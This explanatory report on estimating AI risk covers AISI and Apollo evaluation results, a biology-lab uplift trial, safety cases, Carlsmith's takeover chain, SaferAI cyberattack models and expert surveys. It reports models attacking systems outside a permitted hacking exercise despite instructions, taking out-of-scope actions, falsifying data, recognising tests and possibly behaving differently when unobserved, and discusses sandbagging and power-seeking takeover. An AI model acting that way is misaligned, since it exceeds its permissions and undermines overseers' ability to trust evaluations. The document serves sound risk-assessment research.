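AISI has measured a behaviour much closer to the July intrusions. It gave models difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and counted how often they attacked software outside the exercise. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was in danger. In the results, which AISI published on 28 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

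Sampling uncertainty would give the 29.2% figure a 95% interval of about 21–39% with 100 runs and 25–33% with 500. In either case, the gap between Astra and Sol is too large to be due to chance.

The uncertainty from the choice of test is much larger. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, reports AISI results of 60 attacks in 499 runs for Astra, or 12% (95% interval 9–15%). When AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits, Astra attacked in 2 runs out of 500, or 0.4% (0.05–1.4%). One change to the instructions cut the frequency about thirtyfold. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains why OpenAI's figure is 12% and Help Net Security's is 29.2%.

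Other tests even reverse the order of the two models.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attack on outside targets, AISI simulation | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Substantial attack on a planted target, OpenAI's hardest hacking problems | 0% | 55.4% |
| Flag of severity 3 or higher, OpenAI's simulated coding work | 0.063% | 0.135% |

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. The last two of these three rows support that, but the first does not. The tests measure different behaviours in different situations, so all three results can be right. A forecaster who wants a single frequency of "attacking without permission" has to decide which situations matter.

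AISI also has some evidence from outside simulations. In July, it found actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of a routine test with real internet access, including one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the 122 runs are weaker evidence than 122 independent trials would be. Across AISI's hacking tests that month, Sol took a forbidden or out-of-scope action in 12.6% of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and AISI reported that every model it had checked for this behaviour tried it.

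The frequencies from these hacking tests cannot be used as a value for *u*, because nobody knows how often ordinary work resembles a hacking exercise with internet access left on.

### AI help in a biology laboratory

Some harms depend on what a person does with a model's help. Testers usually estimate how much a model would help by giving it written biology questions, on which leading models beat experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models also help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Together, the tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

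Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group.

They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The most plausible reading is that AI helps modestly, but the results are also compatible with AI slightly reducing the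 chance of success or more than doubling it.

In an estimate of harm, this ratio multiplies the probability of only one of the steps required. Suppose novices had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a biological disaster without AI (an invented figure). If AI changed only their success in the laboratory, the probability would rise to 1.4 in 10,000, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 in 10,000. AI might also change how many people try, which the trial did not measure, or help trained biologists more than novices. The result is for models from mid-2025, so it is not an upper limit for models from late 2026.

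The trial is still better evidence about practical help than any written test. The models' high test scores had suggested a much larger effect, and the people using the models rated them less helpful as the weeks went on.

### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of its samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest.

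Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the model never misbehaves or that it misbehaves in 1% of runs that it does not recognise as tests. The assessor then sees 500 runs without misbehaviour.

| Share of test runs the model recognises | Chance of 500 clean runs if it is unsafe | Probability that it is unsafe, after the test |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 49% |
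| all | 100% | 50% |

The test is nearly conclusive in the first row but provides no evidence in the last, where another million clean runs would not help. The usual margin of error covers only chance variation between runs, so it does not account for this problem. For example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo test, which gives a narrow interval of 0.10–0.27%. Apollo still considers such low rates weak evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days for testing.

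Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model might attack a target because it has worked out that the target is fake, as a person might shoot in a video game. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the 29.2% figure considerably overstates the danger. But according to OpenAI's system card, models from other companies wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting out of scope in earlier incidents. The test result would still be relevant if Astra made the same mistake.

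Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. OpenAI asked another model to pick out the real record from pairs of real and simulated Codex work. It chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell the two apart. OpenAI also compared Astra and Sol using only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, OpenAI found, so its failure to mention a test is less reliable evidence that it did not recognise one.

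### What "low" and "very low" mean

Developers often summarise their test results in words. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and the risk from its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low". Without a numerical range for each word, a reader can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The rating could also rise because the company found new evidence of danger or because it lost confidence in old evidence of safety, for example if the newer model recognised more often that it was being tested.

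Some verbal ratings can be compared with measurements. OpenAI calls the overall prevalence of misaligned behaviour in its Codex simulation "very low". Serious flags affected 0.063% of tasks, but less serious flags, at severity 1 or 2, affected 13.6%, which many people would not call very low. These figures are frequencies of a behaviour, not ratings of overall risk.

Anthropic's 2025 report on possible sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, shows how a company can arrive at such a rating. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected, then considered the most likely ways it might do harm. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Test results supported several steps of the argument, but Anthropic reached the final rating by judgement rather than calculation.

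A company might reasonably worry that a percentage would look more precise than the evidence allows, but it could still define its risk terms by broad ranges of probability. The standard for US intelligence analysts, for example, defines "very unlikely" as a 5–20% chance. Few people would call a 5% chance of catastrophe a very low risk, so a developer has good reason to say what it means by the term.

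### Confidence in a safety case

An argument like the one about Opus 4 is a simple safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Assessors can quantify their confidence in a safety case by assigning a probability to each of its claims. Suppose a case needs four claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence in all four is 0.95^4, or 81%. If they tend to be false together, it could be as high as 95%, and if no two are ever false at once, it is 80%.

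That confidence is not yet a probability of safety, because a model can turn out harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Let *c* be the confidence in the case, *q* the probability of harm if the case is sound, and *r* the probability of harm if it isn't. The overall probability of harm is

*cq* + (1 − *c*)*r*.

With *c* at 80%, *q* at one in a million and *r* at 1%, the result is about 0.2%, or 2,000 times *q*. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making *q* smaller would barely change it. To bring the total down to about 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need 99% confidence in the case as a whole, or a good reason to think that *r* is much lower than 1%.

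A case is stronger if its claims back one another up, so that harm requires all of them to fail. Four independent safeguards that each fail 5% of the time would all fail only once in 160,000 times. But if one cause could defeat all four, they could all fail as often as 5% of the time. Test recognition could be such a cause, because a model that knows when people are watching could pass its behavioural tests, leave nothing suspicious in its written reasoning and avoid being flagged by the monitor. An assessor who counted these three checks as independent would be far too confident.

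## Estimates built from chains of events

An assessor who multiplies the confidence in each claim of a safety case is using a method that engineers have long used to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. They break the path to the accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the large-scale use of this method to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure at a nuclear plant.

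### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree begins with one event and follows what could happen next. Suppose that once a year, an AI agent at a small company mistakenly issues a command to delete the customer database. A software filter stops 90% of such commands, and an employee who has to approve the rest stops 80% of those. If the database is deleted, the company can restore it from a backup 95% of the time.

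| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops the command | 0.9 | 90% |
| The employee stops it | 0.1 × 0.8 | 8% |
| The agent deletes the database and the backup works | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95 | 1.9% |
| The agent deletes the database and the backup fails | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.1% |

A fault tree runs in the other direction. It begins with the accident, here the permanent loss of the data, and works back to the causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. The company loses its data if someone or something deletes the database AND the backup fails. The deletion could come from the agent (2% a year) OR from a hacker (say 3%). If the two are independent, the chance of at least one deletion is

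1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.03) ≈ 4.9%,

and multiplying by the 5% chance that the backup fails gives about 0.25%. The event tree was right about the agent, but it began with the agent's command and so could not include the hacker.

Every probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps. The 5% for the backup should be its failure rate when the database has just been deleted, which may differ from its failure rate in routine checks. If the agent's password also lets it delete backups, the backup might fail half the time after the agent makes a mistake, and the risk from the agent would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

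### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report concerns systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as research and persuasion, and that can make plans and understand what gaining power would involve. To estimate how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

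| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that don't seek power against people's wishes is much harder than building flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 14% |
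| 5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Many different changes could produce such a rise, such as raising steps 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each, which gives 10.4%. Raising step 1 alone to 100% gives only 7.9%.

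The table is most useful for locating disagreements. Someone who accepts five of Carlsmith's figures but puts step 3 at 90% gets 11.6%, and the table shows that they disagree with him about how hard it is to build safe systems. Comparing only their final probabilities would not show this. However, every figure in the table is a judgement, because the steps have no base rates like the backup failure rates an engineer can look up.

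### Why long chains give low numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into many stages and giving each a moderate probability. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives 0.5^6, or about 2%. Trump won, which doesn't prove that 2% was wrong but is a good reason to examine how Silver reached it.

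Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes with such lists: they forget to update on the earlier stages, avoid probabilities near 100%, and leave out other routes to the same outcome.

Failing to update each step's probability on the steps before it can halve an estimate. Suppose society is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. In a careful society each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 20% chance, and in a careless one each has an 80% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, which is 26%. Once the first step has happened, society is probably careless, so the second step has a 68% chance and, if that happens too, the third has a 76% chance. Carlsmith's step 5 needs this kind of adjustment. By then people have deployed AI systems despite their flaws and the systems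 have done a trillion dollars of damage, so precautions have already failed several times.

Caution about high probabilities compounds in a similar way. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%. A forecaster who gives each step 80% because 95% sounds overconfident gets 26%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, also objects to dividing catastrophe, rather than survival, into steps. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that many separate failures could each lead to disaster, while a good outcome needs many things to go right. For example, researchers have to find a way to align the systems, and the organisations that build them have to use it. If survival required six such successes, each with a 65% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of survival would be 7.5%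 and that of catastrophe 92.5%. Multiplying six moderate probabilities therefore gives a low probability for whichever outcome the author has divided into steps.

Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He acknowledges in his report that arguments with many premises can push an estimate too low, states each probability as conditional on the steps before it, and tries versions with fewer steps. He also warns against giving the exact numbers much weight. A defender can add that some outcomes do require several things to happen, and that a single figure for the whole only hides the multiplication behind it. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the method entirely, but it doesn't settle whether 40% is too low for step 5. Carlsmith's estimate also at least doubled within about a year.

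### Routes that the chain leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain gives the probability of catastrophe by one route, which is the total probability only if there are no other routes. Carlsmith's argument covers AI systems that seek power because of flaws in their objectives. It leaves out a pandemic that terrorists design with AI's help, a war between states over AI, and anything after 2070. If the routes he leaves out had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2070, independently of the one he covers, the total would be 1 − 0.949 × 0.97, or about 8%.

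A takeover could also happen without all six of his steps. Step 3 fails in 60% of the futures that reach it, because safe systems turn out not to be much harder to build. A careless developer might still deploy an unsafe system in those futures. If that led to catastrophe in 10% of them, it would add 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3.1 percentage points, to the total.

Engineers can allow for causes that nobody has included by adding an extra probability, called a "leak" term. It serves the same purpose as the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of scenarios, and it is just as hard to estimate.

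### When the steps are uncertain

A forecaster may not want to give a single figure for each step. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 90%, independently of the other's. This gives four equally likely cases.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

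The mean of the last column is 20.7% and the median is 0.9%. The mean is the probability of catastrophe for someone who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on. If there were 400 planets, 100 of each kind, about 83 would suffer a catastrophe, nearly all of the last kind, and 83 out of 400 is about 20.7%. The median measures how dangerous a typical planet is.

*Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer using the name Froolow, applied this kind of calculation to Carlsmith's model. Froolow collected other people's probabilities for the steps, randomly drew one for each step, multiplied them, and repeated the process many times. Most of the resulting probabilities were low, but a minority were very high. The essay's headline estimate was a 1.6% probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, well below what many people on the forum believed.

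The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate one, a forecaster converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. For the four cases in the table, this gives 1.4%, close to the median. As with Freitas-Groff's reference classes, the lowest figures pull the result down.

Critics object that this is the wrong average for the purpose. If the simulated products stand for different ways the world might be, then under the laws of probability the correct average is the ordinary mean, weighted by how likely each is. When the steps are independent, that mean equals the product of the steps' means (0.455 × 0.455 = 0.207 in the example), so the headline figure is low because of the choice of average, not because the steps are uncertain. A geometric mean of odds is a respectable way to pool different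 people's opinions, and Froolow could defend it on that ground, but many of the products match nobody's opinion because each mixes one person's answer for step 1 with another's for step 2.

Drawing the steps' probabilities independently is also a strong assumption. If a single unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, determined both probabilities in the example, they would either both be 1% or both be 90%, and the mean of their product would be 40.5%. If a low probability for one step always came with a high one for the other, the mean would be 0.9%. People who are pessimistic about one of Carlsmith's steps tend to be pessimistic about the others, so independent draws probably understate the ordinary mean.

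The essay still makes a good point about research. If a probability of 20.7% is an average over possible worlds, with a quarter of them at 81% and the rest below 1%, it is useful to find out which kind of world we live in. There would be no such difference to investigate if every world were at 20.7%.

### Modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, have tried to make this method more reliable by starting with a harm that already happens. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

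They began by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. In cybersecurity, the categories they considered allow about 560 combinations. They kept nine that were realistic, common in the past, distinct from one another and likely to become worse with AI. One is a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals break in through software exposed to the internet, encrypt the company's files and threaten to publish them.

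They then divide the expected damage into four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the total would rise about fivefold (1.5^4), to $101 million. A test of hacking ability alone could easily miss most of that increase.

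The chance of success is itself calculated from a chain of steps. The researchers take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims that attackers have, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step included in the scenario does. Within a step, an attacker may have several methods, joined by an AND gate if all of them must work or an OR gate if any one is enough. The researchers add a CHOICE gate for cases where any one would be enough but the attacker can try only one. For example, a thief could send data out through disguised internet traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying one might expose the other. If the methods had 30% and 20% chances of success, an OR gate would give 44%, while a CHOICE gate could give at most 30%.

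In the third step, the researchers use reports of past attacks to estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, and a specialist checks the figures. To test this check, they gave one specialist twelve probabilities with reasons for each, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that a specialist can spot deliberately falsified figures.

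The fourth and fifth steps bring in AI. The researchers use scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as evidence of what a model can do. They ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to complete a given step of the attack if a particular task were the hardest the model could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. The experts then discussed their estimates with each other and made them again.

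Finally, the researchers join the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The test scores are at the top, so a higher score changes the factors below it. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which it repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and calculates the damage. The researchers can state the results as an exceedance probability, such as an *X*% chance of more than $*Y* of damage in a year.

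The simulation avoids a mistake that is easy to make by hand. Experts tend to report the most likely value, which for a lopsided range is below the mean. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the researchers use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If an expert thinks that 20 attacks a year is most likely, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 100, the mean is 31.7. Multiplying the most likely values of two such factors would give only 40% of the correct mean.

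### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the models, damage is significantly higher still with a future AI system that can solve every task in the two tests. In some scenarios AI mainly made attacks more likely to succeed, and in others it mainly increased the number of attackers or attacks. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results assume that attackers can use the AI system's full capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a downloaded model.

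The ransomware scenario shows how much the result depends on who makes the estimates. Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for this scenario, and nine of the 43 approached took part. For the others, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity specialists. They also compared the two groups on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

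The human experts' results were also very lopsided. Their mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, just as the mean in the two-step example was higher than three of the four cases. Taking the median as the best estimate would ignore most of the expected damage.

The simulated experts' estimates were also inconsistent. They sometimes predicted less danger from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. Since their estimates tend to be low, the results for the other eight scenarios may also be too low.

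The methodology has weaknesses that would matter more for a global catastrophe. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, so any route they didn't model counts as impossible. They don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average and leave out most of the variation between attacks, which probably understates the risk if a few attacks do most of the damage. The estimates also depend on test scores, so if a model had deliberately done badly on its tests, every factor that relies on those scores would be too low.

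The researchers think the method could be extended to biological weapons and loss of control. But loss of control has no baseline to measure, because people cannot lose control to AI in a world without AI. The researchers would have to estimate every factor from scratch, as Carlsmith did.

### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the routes that nobody has thought of. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those known only to God, and proposes a way to move events from the third group into the second. One team writes a detailed story of a disaster. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause. The first team publishes the story with the estimates, then writes another story.

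Carpenter and colleagues take the idea from a US government programme on terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a chemistry model to make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers.

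Insurers are well placed to answer such questions about severity because they know what they have insured and where. But in the Atlanta exercise they had to assume that the bomb had gone off. The exercise is therefore a much better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probability, which is the harder part of the problem for AI.

The proposal includes a model of how far an analyst underestimates losses by failing to imagine some disasters. If an imagined disaster happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected loss is λξ a year. An analyst who counts only a share π of such losses underestimates the total by (1 − π)λξ. Suppose there are ten possible disasters, each with a yearly rate of 1% and a cost of $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, and an analyst who counts 30% of it is $700 million too low. The formula is correct, but it measures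 the error against the underwriters' estimates. If the underwriters put the rates ten times too high, an analyst who imagined no disasters would be closer to the true expected loss than they were.

Detailed stories can easily lead to that kind of error. The probability of a bomb at one street corner at one moment is practically zero, so underwriters have to treat the story as an example of a wider class and decide how wide that class is. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. In a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people thought that a Californian earthquake causing a deadly flood was more likely than a deadly flood somewhere in North America, although any flood in California is also a flood in North America. Judging a vivid chain as a whole can therefore push an estimate up, while multiplying the probabilities of its steps can push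 it down.

SaferAI's models show how each step contributes to the total, but their scenarios come mostly from past attacks. The storytellers can go beyond past attacks, but the underwriters must then estimate a probability with little to base it on. A team could combine the two methods by writing new stories first and then breaking them into steps.

### What remains unsolved

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what these models still lack. Several of the SaferAI researchers helped write the report, so some of the criticism comes from people who built the models.

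One unsolved problem is how to handle factors that depend on one another. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Experts would have to make many more estimates to cover all the relationships, and errors in those estimates could cancel out the benefit. Some participants therefore doubted that more detailed models are better when there is so little data.

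The models are also static. They describe one attack against one set of defences, while real defenders respond within hours and change their methods from month to month.

The participants thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk, because no set of scenarios covers everything. But the total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are about right. If experts overestimated the number of attackers tenfold, the total could be too high even with scenarios missing.

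Checking the models is harder still, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Researchers can test parts of a model instead. For example, a randomised trial like the one with novices in a biology laboratory could check a single factor. Murray and colleagues expect criminal groups to make many more ransomware attacks of the kind modelled once AI systems can solve every BountyBench task. That rise should be large enough for security companies to notice, so its absence would count against the model. But such a check would do little to test a chain like Carlsmith's, because nobody can observe its later steps in advance.

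Workshop participants disagreed about using language models to simulate experts. Simulated experts are cheap, and human experts who understand both AI and a particular danger are scarce. But a language model's estimates reflect its training data, and it is odd to ask an AI system how dangerous AI systems are, especially if later systems might have reasons to give a misleading answer.

Participants largely agreed that researchers should build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same precaution first, which would be enough for a company deciding where to spend its money. A regulator checking whether a system is below a legal limit on risk needs an upper bound, which a model cannot provide if it assigns zero probability to the routes to harm it leaves out.

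## Estimates from surveys and forecasting panels

Researchers can also ask many people to estimate the probability of serious harm from AI directly, instead of modelling the chain of events that could lead to it. This takes less work than a detailed model, and the average answer is often more accurate than a single person's because some individual errors cancel out. But the result depends on whom the researchers ask, how they word the question and how they combine the answers.

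### The main results

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which 2,778 people answered in autumn 2023. All had recently published in one of six leading conferences and journals. Of the respondents, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median (middle) answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

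AI Impacts collected responses for the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another and could then revise their answers.

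The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth wave, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. More than four in ten put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* Anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, including a preprint, could qualify for the survey, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

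| Survey | Event caused by AI | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 (AI researchers) | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (AI researchers) | the same | no date | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | median 12% (AI experts), 2.1% (superforecasters) |
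| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 (experts) | death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters), 35% (public) |
| Cybernews, October 2026 (AI researchers) | catastrophe | this century | over 40% of respondents gave at least 10% |

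The tournament and LEAP use the same definition of catastrophe and the same date, so their results are the easiest to compare. LEAP's experts gave a slightly lower probability of catastrophe assuming rapid AI progress than the tournament's AI experts gave overall. The two groups contain different people, so this difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The tournament's estimates also depended heavily on the event being forecast. The AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for the death of 10% of humanity, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth of theirs. The AI Impacts figures are for another event, which includes futures in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control.

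### Slow progress, rapid progress and smaller disasters

LEAP's forecasters estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI under two scenarios for what AI can do in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
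|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the rapid-progress figure for 2030 is more than 12 times the slow-progress one. Under rapid progress, the medians also imply a higher yearly probability until 2050 (about 0.2%) than for the rest of the century (about 0.1%).

Neither column gives an overall probability, which also depends on how likely each scenario is. For example, if slow progress were 70% likely and rapid progress 30% likely, the figures for 2100 would give an overall probability of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%.

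The gap between the columns may also partly reflect factors other than speed. A world in which AI advances rapidly might, for example, have weaker regulation or more rivalry between states. In their written reasons, though, both optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is itself dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity.

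The forecasters consider those smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying by 62% gives overall chances of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

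The 62% chance of a "major AI disaster" is for an event with a threshold of 50 deaths, so a reader who saw only that figure could badly misjudge what the experts fear. The same experts gave a 1% to 5% chance that 10% of humanity would die by 2050, which means over 800 million deaths, at least 16 million times that threshold. The less likely event still has the larger expected loss, since a 1% chance of 800 million deaths is an expected loss of 8 million lives, while a 62% chance of exactly 50 deaths is an expected loss of 31.

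The two criteria for the smaller event, deaths and damage, also differ in severity. An AI error that crashed one airliner could meet the LEAP definition through deaths alone. On the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used in their Delphi study, an accident with 51 deaths would count as "substantial", the middle level, while $100 billion in damage would count as "catastrophic".

LEAP also covered harms that don't necessarily involve deaths. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

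Forecasters also estimated how much of the century's total danger comes from AI. Under rapid progress, the experts' median for a global catastrophe from any cause was 15%, compared with 10% for one related to AI. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Forecasters disagreed partly because they classified catastrophes differently. Some thought AI would play a part in almost any future war or pandemic, while others treated such dangers as largely separate. Two people could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics but give different probabilities of an "AI-related" catastrophe.

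### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The first covered any future advances in AI, the second added "within the next 100 years", and the third covered only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control advanced AI. The first version includes every catastrophe in the third, so its probability cannot be lower. But in 2023 the median answer was 10% for the third version and 5% for each of the other two.

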